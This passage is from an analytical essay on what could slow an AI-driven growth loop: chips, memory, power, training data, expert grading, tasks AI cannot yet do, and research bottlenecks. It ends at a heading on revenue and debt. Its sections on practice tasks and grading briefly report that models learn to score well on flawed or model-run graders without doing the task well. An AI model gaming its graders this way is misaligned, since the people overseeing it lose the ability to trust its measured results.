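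Early growth in the supply of AI chips was unusually easy. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) points out that factories already made close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games, and could switch capacity to AI. Once they have switched, further growth requires new factories, which typically take two to four years to build and equip. The most advanced factories also need machines that only the Dutch company ASML can make.

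**Advanced packaging** joins the processor to its memory in a single unit. Leading AI chips can't work without it, so packaging capacity must have grown roughly as fast as chip production. A timeline in the International Energy Agency's slides *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) shows delays, in years, for packaging, memory, gas turbines, transformers, grid connections and new power lines.

**Memory.** To write each token, a chip has to read the model and all the stored text of the conversation from memory. Agents keep long histories, so they run short of memory before they run short of processing power. Epoch AI calculated that all of Nvidia's newest chips worldwide at the end of 2025, running a large open model, could together write 20 billion tokens a second if each request contained 8,000 tokens of text, but only 500 million if it contained 128,000.

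Li found that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while raw computing power grew only 2.6-fold. Better memory helps explain the difference. Agent capacity probably won't keep growing that fast, because the amount added each quarter is growing more slowly than the total. According to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза*, the chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much agent capacity as those sold a year earlier.

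**Power equipment.** A data center needs transformers to lower the grid's voltage, and some developers also buy gas turbines to avoid waiting for a grid connection. Orders for such turbines rose 70 percent in 2025, according to Eco-Business' *AI’s energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions*, and data centers could have 15 to 27 gigawatts of their own gas power by 2030. But the turbines are now scarce too, so developers also have to wait for them.

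**Grid connection.** A large data center can take one to five years to build, about as long as a solar or wind farm, but the power lines can take three to five times longer, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*. Worldwide, projects totaling more than 2,500 gigawatts are waiting for a connection. These include power plants and batteries as well as data centers, so much of the queue would add to supply. IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030* estimates that better grid technology and more flexible rules could connect up to 1,600 gigawatts in the near term. For example, a data center that agreed to use less power at peak hours might get connected sooner.

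**Electricity.** Data centers of all kinds used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the agency projected 1,000 terawatt-hours for 2030 under governments' stated policies. The agency expected AI facilities to cause about three quarters of the increase.

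The world could generate that much. The IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* puts total consumption at 28,600 terawatt-hours in 2025, so data centers used 1.7 percent of it. The agency expects the total to rise by 2,100 terawatt-hours in two years, four times what data centers would add in five years. The difficulty is getting the power to particular places. In Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland, planned data centers would need far more power than the grids can now support, and the agency says not all of them will be built.

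The agency's projections imply that growth in AI computing power will slow. In April it expected the electricity used by AI data centers to triple by 2030, or grow about 25 percent a year. If the average chip also does 40 percent more work per unit of electricity each year, computing power would grow about 1.7-fold a year (1.25 × 1.4), compared with the recent 2.5-fold growth in chip sales. The agency lowered its outlook because of the bottlenecks, so that outlook could prove too low if suppliers expand faster. The agency raised its projection for 2030 by 50 terawatt-hours between April and November.

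### If the number of chips grows by 30 percent a year

Suppose shortages hold growth in the number of chips to 30 percent a year, while better software and chip designs each year triple the number of agents a chip can run. The number of agents then grows 3.9-fold a year (1.3 × 3). The next table compares this with a case in which the yearly gain in agents per chip slows from threefold in the first year to 2.5-fold, twofold, 1.5-fold and finally 1.2-fold.

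| Year | Agents if efficiency keeps tripling | Agents if efficiency growth slows | Agents if efficiency stays fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 3.9 | 3.9 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 15 | 13 | 1.7 |
| 3 | 59 | 33 | 2.2 |
| 4 | 231 | 64 | 2.9 |
| 5 | 902 | 100 | 3.7 |

As long as efficiency triples every year, the shortage of chips hardly matters. Once efficiency growth slows, the number of agents can't grow much faster than the number of chips. In the middle case, the number of agents grows by only 56 percent in the fifth year, although by then it has risen 100-fold.

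A threefold gain is close to what Gundlach and colleagues attributed to better algorithms, but they measured the cost of a fixed level of ability. Customers usually move to more capable models, which need more computing for each token, so the number of agents running the best models would grow more slowly than in the first column.

Demand for AI may be growing faster than the capacity to supply it. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year at a given price and model size, while the capacity to produce them was growing 3.4-fold. It therefore expected the largest models to become more expensive and ordinary users to move to smaller ones. It calls the demand figure highly uncertain because it includes growth that came from cheaper and better models.

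### Better algorithms, more money and robots

AI companies can make progress without using many more chips. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. An H100 has a top speed of about 10^15 operations a second, so 32,000 of them running at 40 percent of that speed could do 10^26 operations in three months. Those chips would be about 0.2 percent of the world's stock at the start of the year. It is therefore hard to imagine a shortage severe enough to stop companies from training new models, though a milder one could still limit how many customers they serve.

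High rents also give investors a reason to build. An H100 rented around the clock at $3.28 an hour brings in almost $29,000 a year, roughly what the chip cost new, although the owner must also pay for electricity, networking and a building. Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026) reports that Meta, Amazon, Oracle, Google and Microsoft spent $230 billion on capital investment in the third quarter of 2026, 118 percent more than a year earlier.

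Some of that money only bids up the price of scarce parts. Spending by these five companies grew about 2.2-fold in a year, while the computing power sold worldwide grew about 2.5-fold. By this rough comparison, a dollar bought only about 15 percent more computing than a year earlier, even though chips had improved a great deal. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* describes how surging demand in early 2026 raised memory prices as well as the price of renting chips. Memory makers may also hesitate to expand, because their past booms have often ended in gluts.

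OpenAI and Anthropic have also grown by taking a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI notes that their computing power has grown faster than the total supply, but that they still don't use most of it. If they come to hold a large share within a few years, their computing power can then grow only about as fast as the world's.

Robots that build chip factories could eventually speed up construction. Davidson and colleagues considered this chip production loop the most likely to accelerate. They argue that innovation has more than made up for scarcer raw materials in the past.

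They assume that such robots already exist and don't say when the robots will arrive. Until then, agents can speed up only part of the work. Suppose a chip factory takes four years to build, one for planning and three for construction and equipment. If agents finished the planning in a day, construction and equipment would still take three years.

### Experiments need chips too

The shortage may also slow software research, because researchers usually test a new algorithm by training models with it. Cunningham and colleagues note that AI companies often devote a large part of their compute to such experiments. If researchers and experiments are complements, so that each is of little use without the other, a million AI researchers with no extra chips would mostly wait for results.

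Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which describes how easily one input can replace another. A common formula for research effort, giving the two inputs equal weight, is

effort = [½ × L^ρ + ½ × E^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = 1 − 1/σ

where L is the number of researchers, human or AI, and E is now the compute for experiments. If E stays fixed while L grows, research effort rises by these amounts:

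| Increase in researchers | Effort if σ = 0.5 | Effort if σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.8 times | 4.3 times |
| 1,000 times | 2.0 times | 266 times |

When σ is 0.5, no number of researchers can do more than double the effort. When σ is 2, more researchers always help.

In 2025 Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, who later worked on the paper with Cunningham, tried to estimate σ from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute and researchers were substitutes in their simplest model, but complements in a second model that accounted for full-scale experiments becoming more expensive as the best AI models grow. The answer therefore depends on whether researchers need experiments near full scale, which the study didn't settle. The data also cover only human researchers, and AI agents might learn more from each experiment or manage with smaller ones.

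The second result is plausible. Cunningham and colleagues point out that progress in algorithms has historically depended on growing compute, and Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. When chips are scarce, companies also have to divide them between research and serving customers. In December, Musk was looking for chips to rent so that he could move customers' requests onto them and free part of his Colossus 2 supercomputer for training.

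### Delays and ceilings

A delay makes each round of the loop take longer but doesn't change the loop's strength. If every round doubles the number of agents and takes one year, the number rises about 1,000-fold in ten years. If each round takes three years, it rises only about tenfold. Most of the shortages of 2026 cause delays of this kind. Manufacturers know how to make more memory, turbines and transformers, and grid companies know how to build power lines, but the work takes time. A long enough delay could still end the expansion if investors stopped paying for it or local voters blocked the sites.

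A ceiling is more serious because it reduces a link's elasticity to zero. Electricity is a distant ceiling at the growth rate the International Energy Agency projects, since data centers would take about 28 years to use as much as the whole world does now. If their use doubled every year, they would reach that level in less than six years. Power companies can raise this ceiling by building more plants, but probably not fast enough to match yearly doubling for long.

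Limits on chips would weaken the loop most. If chips stopped improving, the 13 percent threshold in Davidson, Halperin and colleagues' growth model would rise to about 40 percent. If companies also couldn't increase the number of chips, only better software could add to the AI workforce. Even with AI doing all the software research, the loop strength would then be below one if that research needed more compute for experiments.

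## Could a shortage of data stop it?

AI companies need data as well as chips, and a model learns from different data at different stages. It learns language and general knowledge by predicting the next token in public text, such as websites, books and computer code. It gets better at solving problems by practicing on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics exercises. To do a particular job, it may also need records of people doing that job, such as an accountant's spreadsheet edits or the hand movements of someone folding laundry.

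Public text is abundant but grows slowly. Practice tasks are easy to produce in mathematics and programming but expensive to produce in most other fields. Records of real work are the scarcest, because companies keep them private or nobody made them.

### The forecast that text would run out

The best-known forecast of a shortage is *Will we run out of data?* by Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022, updated in 2024). They estimated that the web pages in Google's index held about 510 trillion tokens, with a 95 percent range from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. Only 10 to 40 percent of that was good enough for training, but a model can usefully train on the same text more than once, which they treated as multiplying the supply by three to five. These adjustments gave the equivalent of about 400 trillion tokens.

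The largest training sets then held about 10 trillion tokens and had been growing 2.4-fold a year. At that rate they would reach 400 trillion in a little over four years. The median forecast for reaching that size was therefore 2028, with a range from 2026 to 2032.

Other sources of text would not have helped much. Private messages and social media posts would have delayed the shortage by about a year and a half, and using them would have seriously harmed people's privacy. Ten million people typing eight hours a day could write 70 trillion words in a year, but their wages would come to hundreds of billions of dollars.

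Training sets have probably grown more slowly than the forecast assumed. To approximate the ideal number of training tokens, Villalobos and colleagues use a standard rule that multiplies the number of training operations by 3.3 and takes the square root. A run of 10^26 operations would need 18 trillion tokens, and Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models with less compute than that. A company that wanted a smaller model, which is cheaper to run, might use 41 trillion tokens, a tenth of the estimated supply. This is a rough check because AI companies don't publish these figures.

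The best training text could run out well before the rest. Elon Musk has claimed that AI companies have already used up nearly all human knowledge, according to TRT World's *Musk says all human knowledge for AI training already 'exhausted'*. But the sharp fall in pretraining loss at OpenAI in 2026 suggests that the company either still had useful text or had learned to get more out of the text it had.

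Researchers disagree about the extent to which better methods can replace data. Cunningham and colleagues cite several papers in which researchers expect a lack of high-quality data to hold AI back. They also cite one paper's finding that most progress in algorithms works like extra data, because it lets a model learn as much from less text.

### Training on AI output

AI can also write its own training data, known as synthetic data. By early 2024 OpenAI's models were reportedly producing 100 billion words a day, or about 36 trillion a year.

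Training models repeatedly on AI output can cause model collapse, in which they become repetitive and unrealistic. Suppose 1 percent of human texts contain a certain unusual idea, and a model that has learned this proportion correctly writes 100 texts. There is a 37 percent chance that none of them contains the idea. In that case, a second model trained only on those texts would never learn it, and neither would any later model in the chain. Over many rounds, more rare material disappears this way.

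Villalobos and colleagues describe studies in which mixing human text with synthetic text reduces model collapse. Collapse is therefore mainly a danger for companies that can't tell the two apart, which is getting harder as AI output fills the web. Even text bought from people may be AI-generated. The critical blog post *"AI Inbreeding" Is Making An Already Bad Problem Even Worse*, from Planet Earth and Beyond, relays New Scientist interviews with low-paid workers who were supposed to write conversations for AI training but had ChatGPT write them, though a few interviews can't show how common this is.

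OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, predicted in 2023 that synthetic data would work once models were smart enough to make good data, according to WBUR's *What happens when you train your AI on AI-generated data?* (2025). So far, synthetic data has worked best where something other than the model can check the result. For example, a model can attempt a mathematics problem 1,000 times, and a program can keep only the correct attempts. The next model then trains on better work than the first one usually produces.

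### Practice tasks

Reinforcement learning applies this idea on a large scale through practice tasks, and it became central to AI training around the time progress sped up. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its capabilities index grew almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before. The timing doesn't prove that practice tasks caused the speedup, since companies also began to let models reason for longer before answering.

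However, one exception supports the link to reinforcement learning. Epoch AI examined four measures of ability, and progress sped up on all but one. That one tests whether a model can write working code within five attempts and without outside tools, a kind of work that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on.

Outside mathematics and programming, companies have to build a place for models to practice. ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier* gives the example of a model that needs to make better slides. A data supplier builds a copy of PowerPoint and hires consultants and designers to write a grading guide. The model then makes many sets of slides and learns to imitate the ones that get good grades.

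Good tasks and reliable grading cost far more than the imitation websites themselves. SemiAnalysis puts the price of a website at about $20,000 and says OpenAI has bought hundreds, which would come to several million dollars. Anthropic reportedly discussed spending over $1 billion in a year on practice environments, according to Barber and Denain. They interviewed 18 people in the industry for *An FAQ on Reinforcement Learning Environments*. The interviewees worried most about models that find ways to get high grades without doing the task, and also found it hard to produce more tasks without lowering the quality.

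Faulty tasks are common even in programming. Huxiu's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026) reports that 59.4 percent of 138 problems checked from SWE-bench Verified, a well-known programming test, had serious flaws, and that OpenAI stopped using the test. A model that trains on tasks like these can learn to satisfy a broken grader. Chinese AI companies have begun to measure how much each data purchase improves their models, and they blacklist suppliers whose data is poor.

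### Expertise by the hour

Many of the experts who write and grade these tasks work through Mercor, an American company that started out in recruitment. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026) cites a report by The Information that Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70 percent more than a year earlier. About 91 percent of that revenue came from companies that build AI models. Investors valued Mercor at $20 billion in November, according to *Mercor Raises $750 Million for AI Training Platform* (PYMNTS, 2026).

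Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI* reports that, according to Mercor's chief executive, AI companies want three to four times as much expert work as he can supply. He has an interest in saying so, but the supply is certainly small. Mercor pays its experts more than $4 million a day at an average of $111 an hour. That is about 36,000 hours of work a day, or 4,500 people working full-time.

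AI companies could afford much more. If building good practice tasks for an occupation cost $100 million, an invented but generous figure, covering 800 occupations would cost $80 billion, about a third of what the five largest American spenders on data centers invested in the third quarter of 2026 alone. A company with more revenue can also pay experts to produce more data, which it can't do with old public text.

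But an hour of a surgeon's time doesn't get cheaper the way computing does, and Mercor pays about two thirds of its revenue to its experts. Better models also make useful tasks harder to write. The mathematician Bogdan Grechuk, who trains models for the data company Surge AI, told Fast Company that he writes problems he expects no model to solve for two years, and then the latest ChatGPT solves them in half an hour.

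Records of real work are expensive too. Huxiu reports that AI companies in China pay 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (roughly $150 to $450) for some records of the steps a user took, and about 10,000 yuan for a complete record of a work task. When the founder of a profitable app asked a friend at DeepSeek for advice, the friend told him to sell his data instead.

### Does more use make models better?

If agents produce such records as they work, the loop could create its own data. More people would use AI, their use would show where it fails, and better models would attract still more use. Cunningham and colleagues include a version of this loop for the whole economy, following a 2025 paper by Farboodi and others, in which growth generates data and data makes AI more capable. Its strength is

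(response of output to capability) × (response of data to output) × (response of capability to data)

They assume that the middle term is one, meaning that 1 percent more output brings 1 percent more data. If the other two terms were 0.5 and 0.2 (invented numbers), the loop strength would be 0.1. A loop that weak would help the other loops a little but could not drive growth by itself. Hardly any figures exist on what AI companies spend on data, so nobody can yet estimate the real values.

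Zhang and Zhang model the same loop as competition between AI companies. A company with a slightly better model attracts more users, learns more from them and pulls further ahead. Whether it takes the whole market depends on how efficiently it learns and how fast its data goes out of date. Suppose it gains 100,000 useful records a month, but 5 percent of its stock becomes useless each month because software and prices change. Its stock will stop growing at 2 million records unless use keeps rising. Winning customers from a rival also shifts data between companies without adding to the total, so this mechanism could produce a monopoly without making AI as a whole improve faster.

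The loop already works in programming. According to the SemiAnalysis article *RL Environments and RL for Science*, user data allowed the coding-tool companies Cursor and Windsurf to train competitive models without the resources of a large AI company. When programmers accept, edit or delete a tool's suggestion, they leave a clear record of whether it was good.

Most use is less informative. Someone who asks an agent for advice on a difficult employee may never report what happened, and many businesses don't allow AI companies to train on their data. Ordinary requests also repeat what the model has already learned.

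The loop also weakens as models improve. Suppose an agent handles a million customer requests a month and fails on 10 percent of them. If staff correct every failure, the company gets 100,000 corrected examples to learn from. Once the agent fails on only 1 percent, the company gets 10,000, and it would need ten million requests a month to get as many as before.

A weak data loop would matter more if extra compute couldn't make up for it. Zhang and Zhang treat compute and data as complements, with an elasticity of substitution of about 0.83. With that elasticity and equal weights in the previous section's formula, ten times as much compute with no new data raises research effort only 2.8-fold. A thousand times as much raises it about tenfold, and no amount can raise it more than 32-fold. They chose that elasticity to fit the way models improve with scale, and better algorithms or synthetic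 data could raise the limit.

### Why some kinds of work would lag

Progress could be very uneven because some kinds of work cost far more to check than others. A computer can test a short program for a fraction of a cent. If a Mercor expert at $111 an hour needs ten minutes to grade an answer, each grade costs $18.50, and grading a million practice attempts costs $18.5 million. Companies avoid most of this cost by having a second model grade the work using an expert's guide, but the first model may then learn to produce answers that score well without being good.

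Even an expert often can't grade a management decision, because the market and the staff may have changed by the time it shows results. Lee (2026) notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that people may disagree about whether a finished task was done well, and that goals can change during the work. Care work has similar problems, and a company can't let a model learn by making thousands of mistakes on real patients. SemiAnalysis reports that reinforcement learning helped least where success was hard to define.

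The supply of data for physical work has grown quickly. Lorica (2026), in *Something changed in how AI gets fed*, describes one company that trained robots on more than a million hours of video of people, roughly 170 years of one person's waking life. Another turned 1,900 hours of film into more than 18,000 hours of training data for robots. Both datasets needed elaborate processing, because a video of someone washing a glass doesn't record how hard they grip it.

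None of this has stopped the loop inside AI companies, where much of the work is programming and experiments with measurable results. According to The Indian Express, METR saw no significant bottleneck to further progress at Anthropic. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* adds that a large batch of new data might have started the company's recent acceleration but can't explain why it has lasted. These findings apply to abilities that are easy to measure, which also have the most data.

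A shortage of data therefore seems much more likely to narrow the loop than to stop it. AI could keep improving quickly in programming, mathematics and AI research, and bring in enough money to pay experts in law, finance and medicine. It would improve more slowly in management, care and much physical work, which would produce the narrow acceleration that Cunningham and colleagues describe.

How long the gap lasts depends on whether AI becomes able to learn from less data. Dwarkesh (2025) argues in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that AI companies wouldn't pay to teach models Excel in advance if they expected models to learn on the job soon. But teaching a skill once and copying it to every agent would save money even if each agent could learn it on its own, so the spending is weak evidence of what companies expect.

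His example from robotics is more convincing. People need very little practice to do useful work with today's robots by remote control, which suggests that the hardware is good enough and the learning method is at fault. A better method could end the shortage of robot data without any new recordings. Dwarkesh finds it implausible that AIs doing research could discover such a method when they lack a child's ability to learn. Since he wrote that, AI models have solved famous mathematical problems despite the same weakness, although finding a new learning method would take experiments as well as insight.

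## Could the tasks AI cannot do hold growth down?

If AI gets extremely good at programming and mathematics but improves slowly at care, management and building, the gain to the whole economy depends on how well more programming and mathematics can replace those other kinds of work. In a hospital, for example, they can't fully do so, because it needs nurses no matter how much software it has.

Such tasks are complements, which means that the elasticity of substitution between them, σ, is below one.

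### A ceiling on output

Suppose AI can automate half of the economy's tasks, and output is

Y = 1 / (0.5/x₁ + 0.5/x₂)

where x₁ is the amount of work done on the tasks AI can automate and x₂ is the amount done on the rest. This is the earlier formula for research effort with σ equal to 0.5. If x₁ and x₂ both start at 1, output is 1. If AI then makes x₁ unlimited, the first term disappears and output rises to 1 ÷ 0.5, or 2. Output only doubles, which over ten years is growth of about 7 percent a year.

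If AI can automate 90 percent of tasks, the weight on the rest falls to 0.1 and the ceiling is tenfold, or about 26 percent a year for ten years. The ceiling depends heavily on σ:

| σ | Ceiling with half of tasks automated | Ceiling with 90 percent automated |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.3 times | 2.2 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 10 times |
| 0.8 | 16 times | 10,000 times |
| 1 or more | none | none |

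A ceiling of 10,000 times is too high to matter in practice, so the slow tasks hold growth down only if σ is well below one. Nobody has measured σ well for tasks. The closest evidence is the economist Alwyn Young's 2025 estimate of 0.4 to 0.5, but that is for capital and labor as a whole.

These ceilings also assume that people stay in their old jobs. If everyone whose work AI took over moved to the remaining tasks, x₂ would double in the first case and rise tenfold in the second. Output would then rise fourfold or 100-fold. The larger figure matches Erdil and Besiroglu's example of a burst of automation. But a programmer can't become a surgeon in a year, so the economy would probably start near the lower ceiling and take a long time to approach the higher one.

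### Why productive industries shrink

In the 1960s the economist William Baumol pointed out that a string quartet takes as many musicians to perform as it did in Beethoven's time. Musicians' pay has still risen, because otherwise they would leave for industries where workers now produce more and earn more. Concerts have therefore become more expensive compared with manufactured goods. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease.

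When an industry becomes much more productive, its product gets cheaper, and if people don't buy much more of it, the industry's share of spending shrinks. In the formula above, suppose x₁ doubles every year while x₂ stays the same. Output grows by 33 percent in the first year, 20 percent in the second and only 3 percent in the fifth. By then the automated tasks receive 3 percent of all spending, down from half, so another doubling adds little to output and growth depends almost entirely on the slow tasks.

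Computers fit this pattern. *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes the economist Charles Jones as noting that a desk computer now has about 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but its owner is not 100 million times more productive. Software makes up roughly 2 percent of American output. The same formula implies that unlimited software would raise output by only about 2 percent if it took over no new tasks.

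That condition matters a great deal, because AI companies are trying to make software that does take over new tasks.

### How much automation has added

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied this reasoning to AI in a 2019 paper. They treated AI as a continuation of automation and concluded that bottlenecks might limit its effect on growth. They also found that growth could explode if AI completely took over the production of both goods and ideas.

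Charles Jones has since developed the argument under the name "weak links". *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) gives the example of a computer that inverts matrices quickly while a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. Jones expects growth to speed up only after automation has removed the vast majority of such links.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, tried to measure how much automation has contributed so far. In their model, a company switches a task from a worker to a machine when the two cost the same, so the switch saves nothing at first. The savings come later because machines improve faster than people. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines' productivity at a given task has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than workers'. If a task cost $10 either way when the company switched, and the worker's productivity then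 stayed the same, a machine that improved by 3 percent a year would do it for about $5.50 after 20 years.

They then calculated what would have happened if American businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, while machines and workers improved as they actually did. Growth in total factor productivity up to 2023 would have been 87 percent lower. The tasks not yet automated would soon have limited the gains from better machines, so most of the productivity growth came from automating more tasks. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk by Jones and Tonetti, attributes around half of past economic growth to automation. That figure is a share of all economic growth, including growth from sources other than productivity.

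The 87 percent figure is uncertain. Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to find out which tasks companies had automated and when, a step they call "heroic". They also assume that companies automate the tasks with the highest labor costs first, and describe their numbers as preliminary.

They simulate a future economy in which automation produces more ideas and the ideas allow more automation. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth speeds up for at least 50 years but reaches only 2.5 percent by 2075. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, income becomes infinite around 2060, but only once machines take over the last weak links.

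The result depends mostly on how fast automation spreads. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) quotes figures from an earlier version of the paper, in which output was 4 percent higher by 2040 and an explosion might become detectable after 2100. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a critical blog post, notes that growth in the fastest scenario reaches 13 percent by 2040. That would be faster than Japan or China grew in their best decades. The blogger expects at least 30 percent by 2040 because automation could come earlier than Jones and Tonetti assume.

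Forecasts for the next ten years differ for similar reasons. Jones and Tonetti cite the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth. Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his choices and estimated 0.7 points.

### A race between automation and bottlenecks

The formula with σ equal to 0.5 helps explain why Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if automation is fast enough. If machines can do any amount of the automated work and everyone moves to the remaining tasks, output is proportional to 1/h², where h is the share of tasks that people still do.

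When people do half of all tasks, automating one more percentage point of tasks raises output by 4 percent. When they do 10 percent, it raises output by 23 percent, and when they do only 2 percent, it raises output fourfold. Growth therefore depends on how quickly the human share shrinks relative to its current size. For output to grow by 2 percent a year, the human share must shrink by 1 percent a year. For 30 percent growth, it must shrink by about 12 percent a year, halving about every five years.

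This also explains how a century of automation could coincide with steady growth. Automating more tasks raises machines' share of income, but falling machine prices lower it. Jones and Tonetti describe a 2024 paper by Benjamin Jones and X. Liu in which the two effects cancel out, and growth stays steady even though people still do much of the work.

If tasks are complements, explosive growth requires AI to do more than about 13 percent of all work, the threshold in Davidson and colleagues' baseline. The baseline sets AI's weight in each activity equal to the share of tasks it does. With complements, its weight is its share of total cost, and that share falls as AI gets cheaper. The next table shows how many tasks AI would have to do to keep a weight of 13.3 percent when σ is 0.5.

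| AI's output per task, compared with people's | Share of tasks AI must do |
|---|---|
| the same | 13% |
| 10 times | 61% |
| 100 times | 94% |
| 1,000 times | 99.4% |

As the tasks AI already does become cheaper, it must take over new ones fast enough to keep its share of costs above the threshold. This rough calculation is somewhat too strict because it leaves out the extra growth from automating each new task. But it suggests that explosive growth requires AI to do most kinds of work, which is a much harder condition than reaching 13 percent.

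Companies can also remove a weak link by finding a new way to do the task instead of automating the current one. Jones and Tonetti give the example of tilling soil, which people did by hand, then with an ox and plow, and now with a satellite-guided tractor. The task is still essential, but new methods have made it far less of a constraint. AI could invent more such methods for tasks that are slow today.

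### More ideas than scientists can test

Bottlenecks in research would slow growth the most, because every loop that improves technology depends on research. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, who reported that AI saves them an average of nearly seven hours a week. But 41 percent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while 25 percent said it had shrunk.

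Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that 44 percent of respondents said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages, such as experiments and data collection, over the past two years. Among scientists who save time with AI, 46 percent spend more than a quarter of the saved time checking its output. Someone who saves seven hours and spends a quarter of them checking keeps a little over five.

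A larger backlog means that scientists think of ideas faster than they can test them. They may still be testing as many as before or more, so the backlog doesn't show that discovery has slowed. A longer list could make each experiment more valuable if scientists can pick out the best ideas. The survey didn't measure the quality of the hypotheses, though Codreanu told Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, that many seem worth considering. About half of the scientists said AI encouraged them to choose safer projects, which could make the extra ideas less useful. The survey recruited people through online panels and may include too many frequent AI users.

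Scientists' use of AI shows a similar gap. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) analyzes 207,000 research sessions. According to a Korean summary, *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), gathering data accounts for 28.6 percent of research time but only 11.5 percent of sessions in the general Claude app, while writing accounts for 16 percent of the time and 32 percent of sessions.

If data gathering stayed as slow as it is now and AI made the rest of research unlimited, the formula with σ of 0.5 would cap research output at about 3.5 times its present level. If scientists spent all the time they saved on gathering data, the cap would rise to about 12 times. Fields with little physical work could gain more. In Anthropic's scenarios, research output in statistics and computer science roughly doubles with AI's present abilities and rises as much as 15- or 16-fold if AI does every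 nonphysical step. These scenarios show what follows from their assumptions and are not forecasts.

AI research involves little physical work, so this evidence is less of a problem for the loop inside AI companies, although their experiments still need chips. It matters more for research in other fields, which would have to speed up for better AI to improve medicine, materials and machines. Laboratory robots could help, but the biomedical data scientist James Zou told Hall that automated labs are so far mostly limited to some kinds of chemistry, and that work with animals is much harder to automate.

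### Trials, buildings and trust

Drug development shows how a slow step can limit the value of a fast one. Suppose, using plausible round numbers, that a new drug takes four years of laboratory research, seven years of human trials and one year for approval. AI that finished the laboratory work in a day would cut the total from 12 years to eight. Researchers would still have to wait to see whether patients got better or had side effects. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* acknowledges that policy and operations hold back many parts of drug development more than science does.

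AI can make clinical trials more productive without making them faster. Only about one in ten drugs that enter human trials reaches the market. If better research raised that to one in five, the same number of trials would produce twice as many drugs. Companies could also run more trials at once if they could find enough patients and doctors. Long trials delay the benefits of AI, but a shortage of patients would limit those benefits until the shortage ended.

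Construction is a clearer case of a task that has stayed slow. By official figures, American builders produce less per worker than they did in 1970, despite half a century of better computers. Construction makes up 4 to 5 percent of American output. If it alone stood still and everything else became unlimited, total output would level off at more than 20 times its current level, assuming σ is 0.5. An economy growing by 30 percent a year would take over 11 years to reach that level, though its growth would slow well before then.

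One slow industry therefore can't prevent a period of explosive growth, but several together might. Health care, education and construction account for roughly a quarter of American spending. If none of the three grew, total output could rise to at most about four times its current level. They will probably grow at least a little, because AI can already help with medical records, lesson plans and building designs.

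In offices, people's time and trust limit what agents can do. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August 2026, the agents employees directed were working six times as many hours as the employees themselves. Reading everything their agents produced would take even nontechnical staff half their working week. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that agents spend about 80 percent of their session time waiting for a person to respond.

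If agents never had to wait, they could do up to five times as much work in the same time. But the extra work would also need about five times as much chip capacity, because idle agents use very little compute. Employees may check agents' work less as agents get more reliable, and companies can design work so that agents need approval only for important decisions. This bottleneck could therefore ease much faster than the ones in construction or medicine, though the law will still require some approvals.

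For other tasks, people may want a human even when AI does the work equally well. They might prefer a human nurse, judge or childminder, and they still pay to hear a string quartet in person. But Baumol's example also shows that this preference can be weak. Recordings let millions of people hear one performance, and people now do most of their listening without a musician in the room. If a human tutor cost $60 an hour and an equally good AI tutor cost 60 cents, many families that preferred the human would probably choose the AI.

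Wages should help show whether tasks only humans can do are holding growth back. If they are, employers will compete for people who can do them, and pay for that work will rise quickly. If AI can do almost everything, wages could fall while output grows. Anthropic's *Scenarios for our Economic Future*, which models the American economy in 2030 and treats jobs as bundles of tasks, finds a similar pattern. Wages stay flat or rise when AI increases growth to as much as twice its normal rate, but knowledge workers' pay and job prospects suffer in the scenarios where growth is faster than ever before.

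## Could the money run out?

Chipmakers and builders expect payment when they deliver, but most of the revenue meant to cover AI investment will come later, if at all. The loop therefore depends partly on investors, who supply money because they expect AI companies to earn far more in future. The companies spend that money on compute, and better models make forecasts of high earnings easier to believe. The loop can also run in reverse. If investors lower their forecasts, AI companies can afford less compute and their models improve more slowly, which gives investors reason to lower their forecasts again.

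### Revenue, investment and debt

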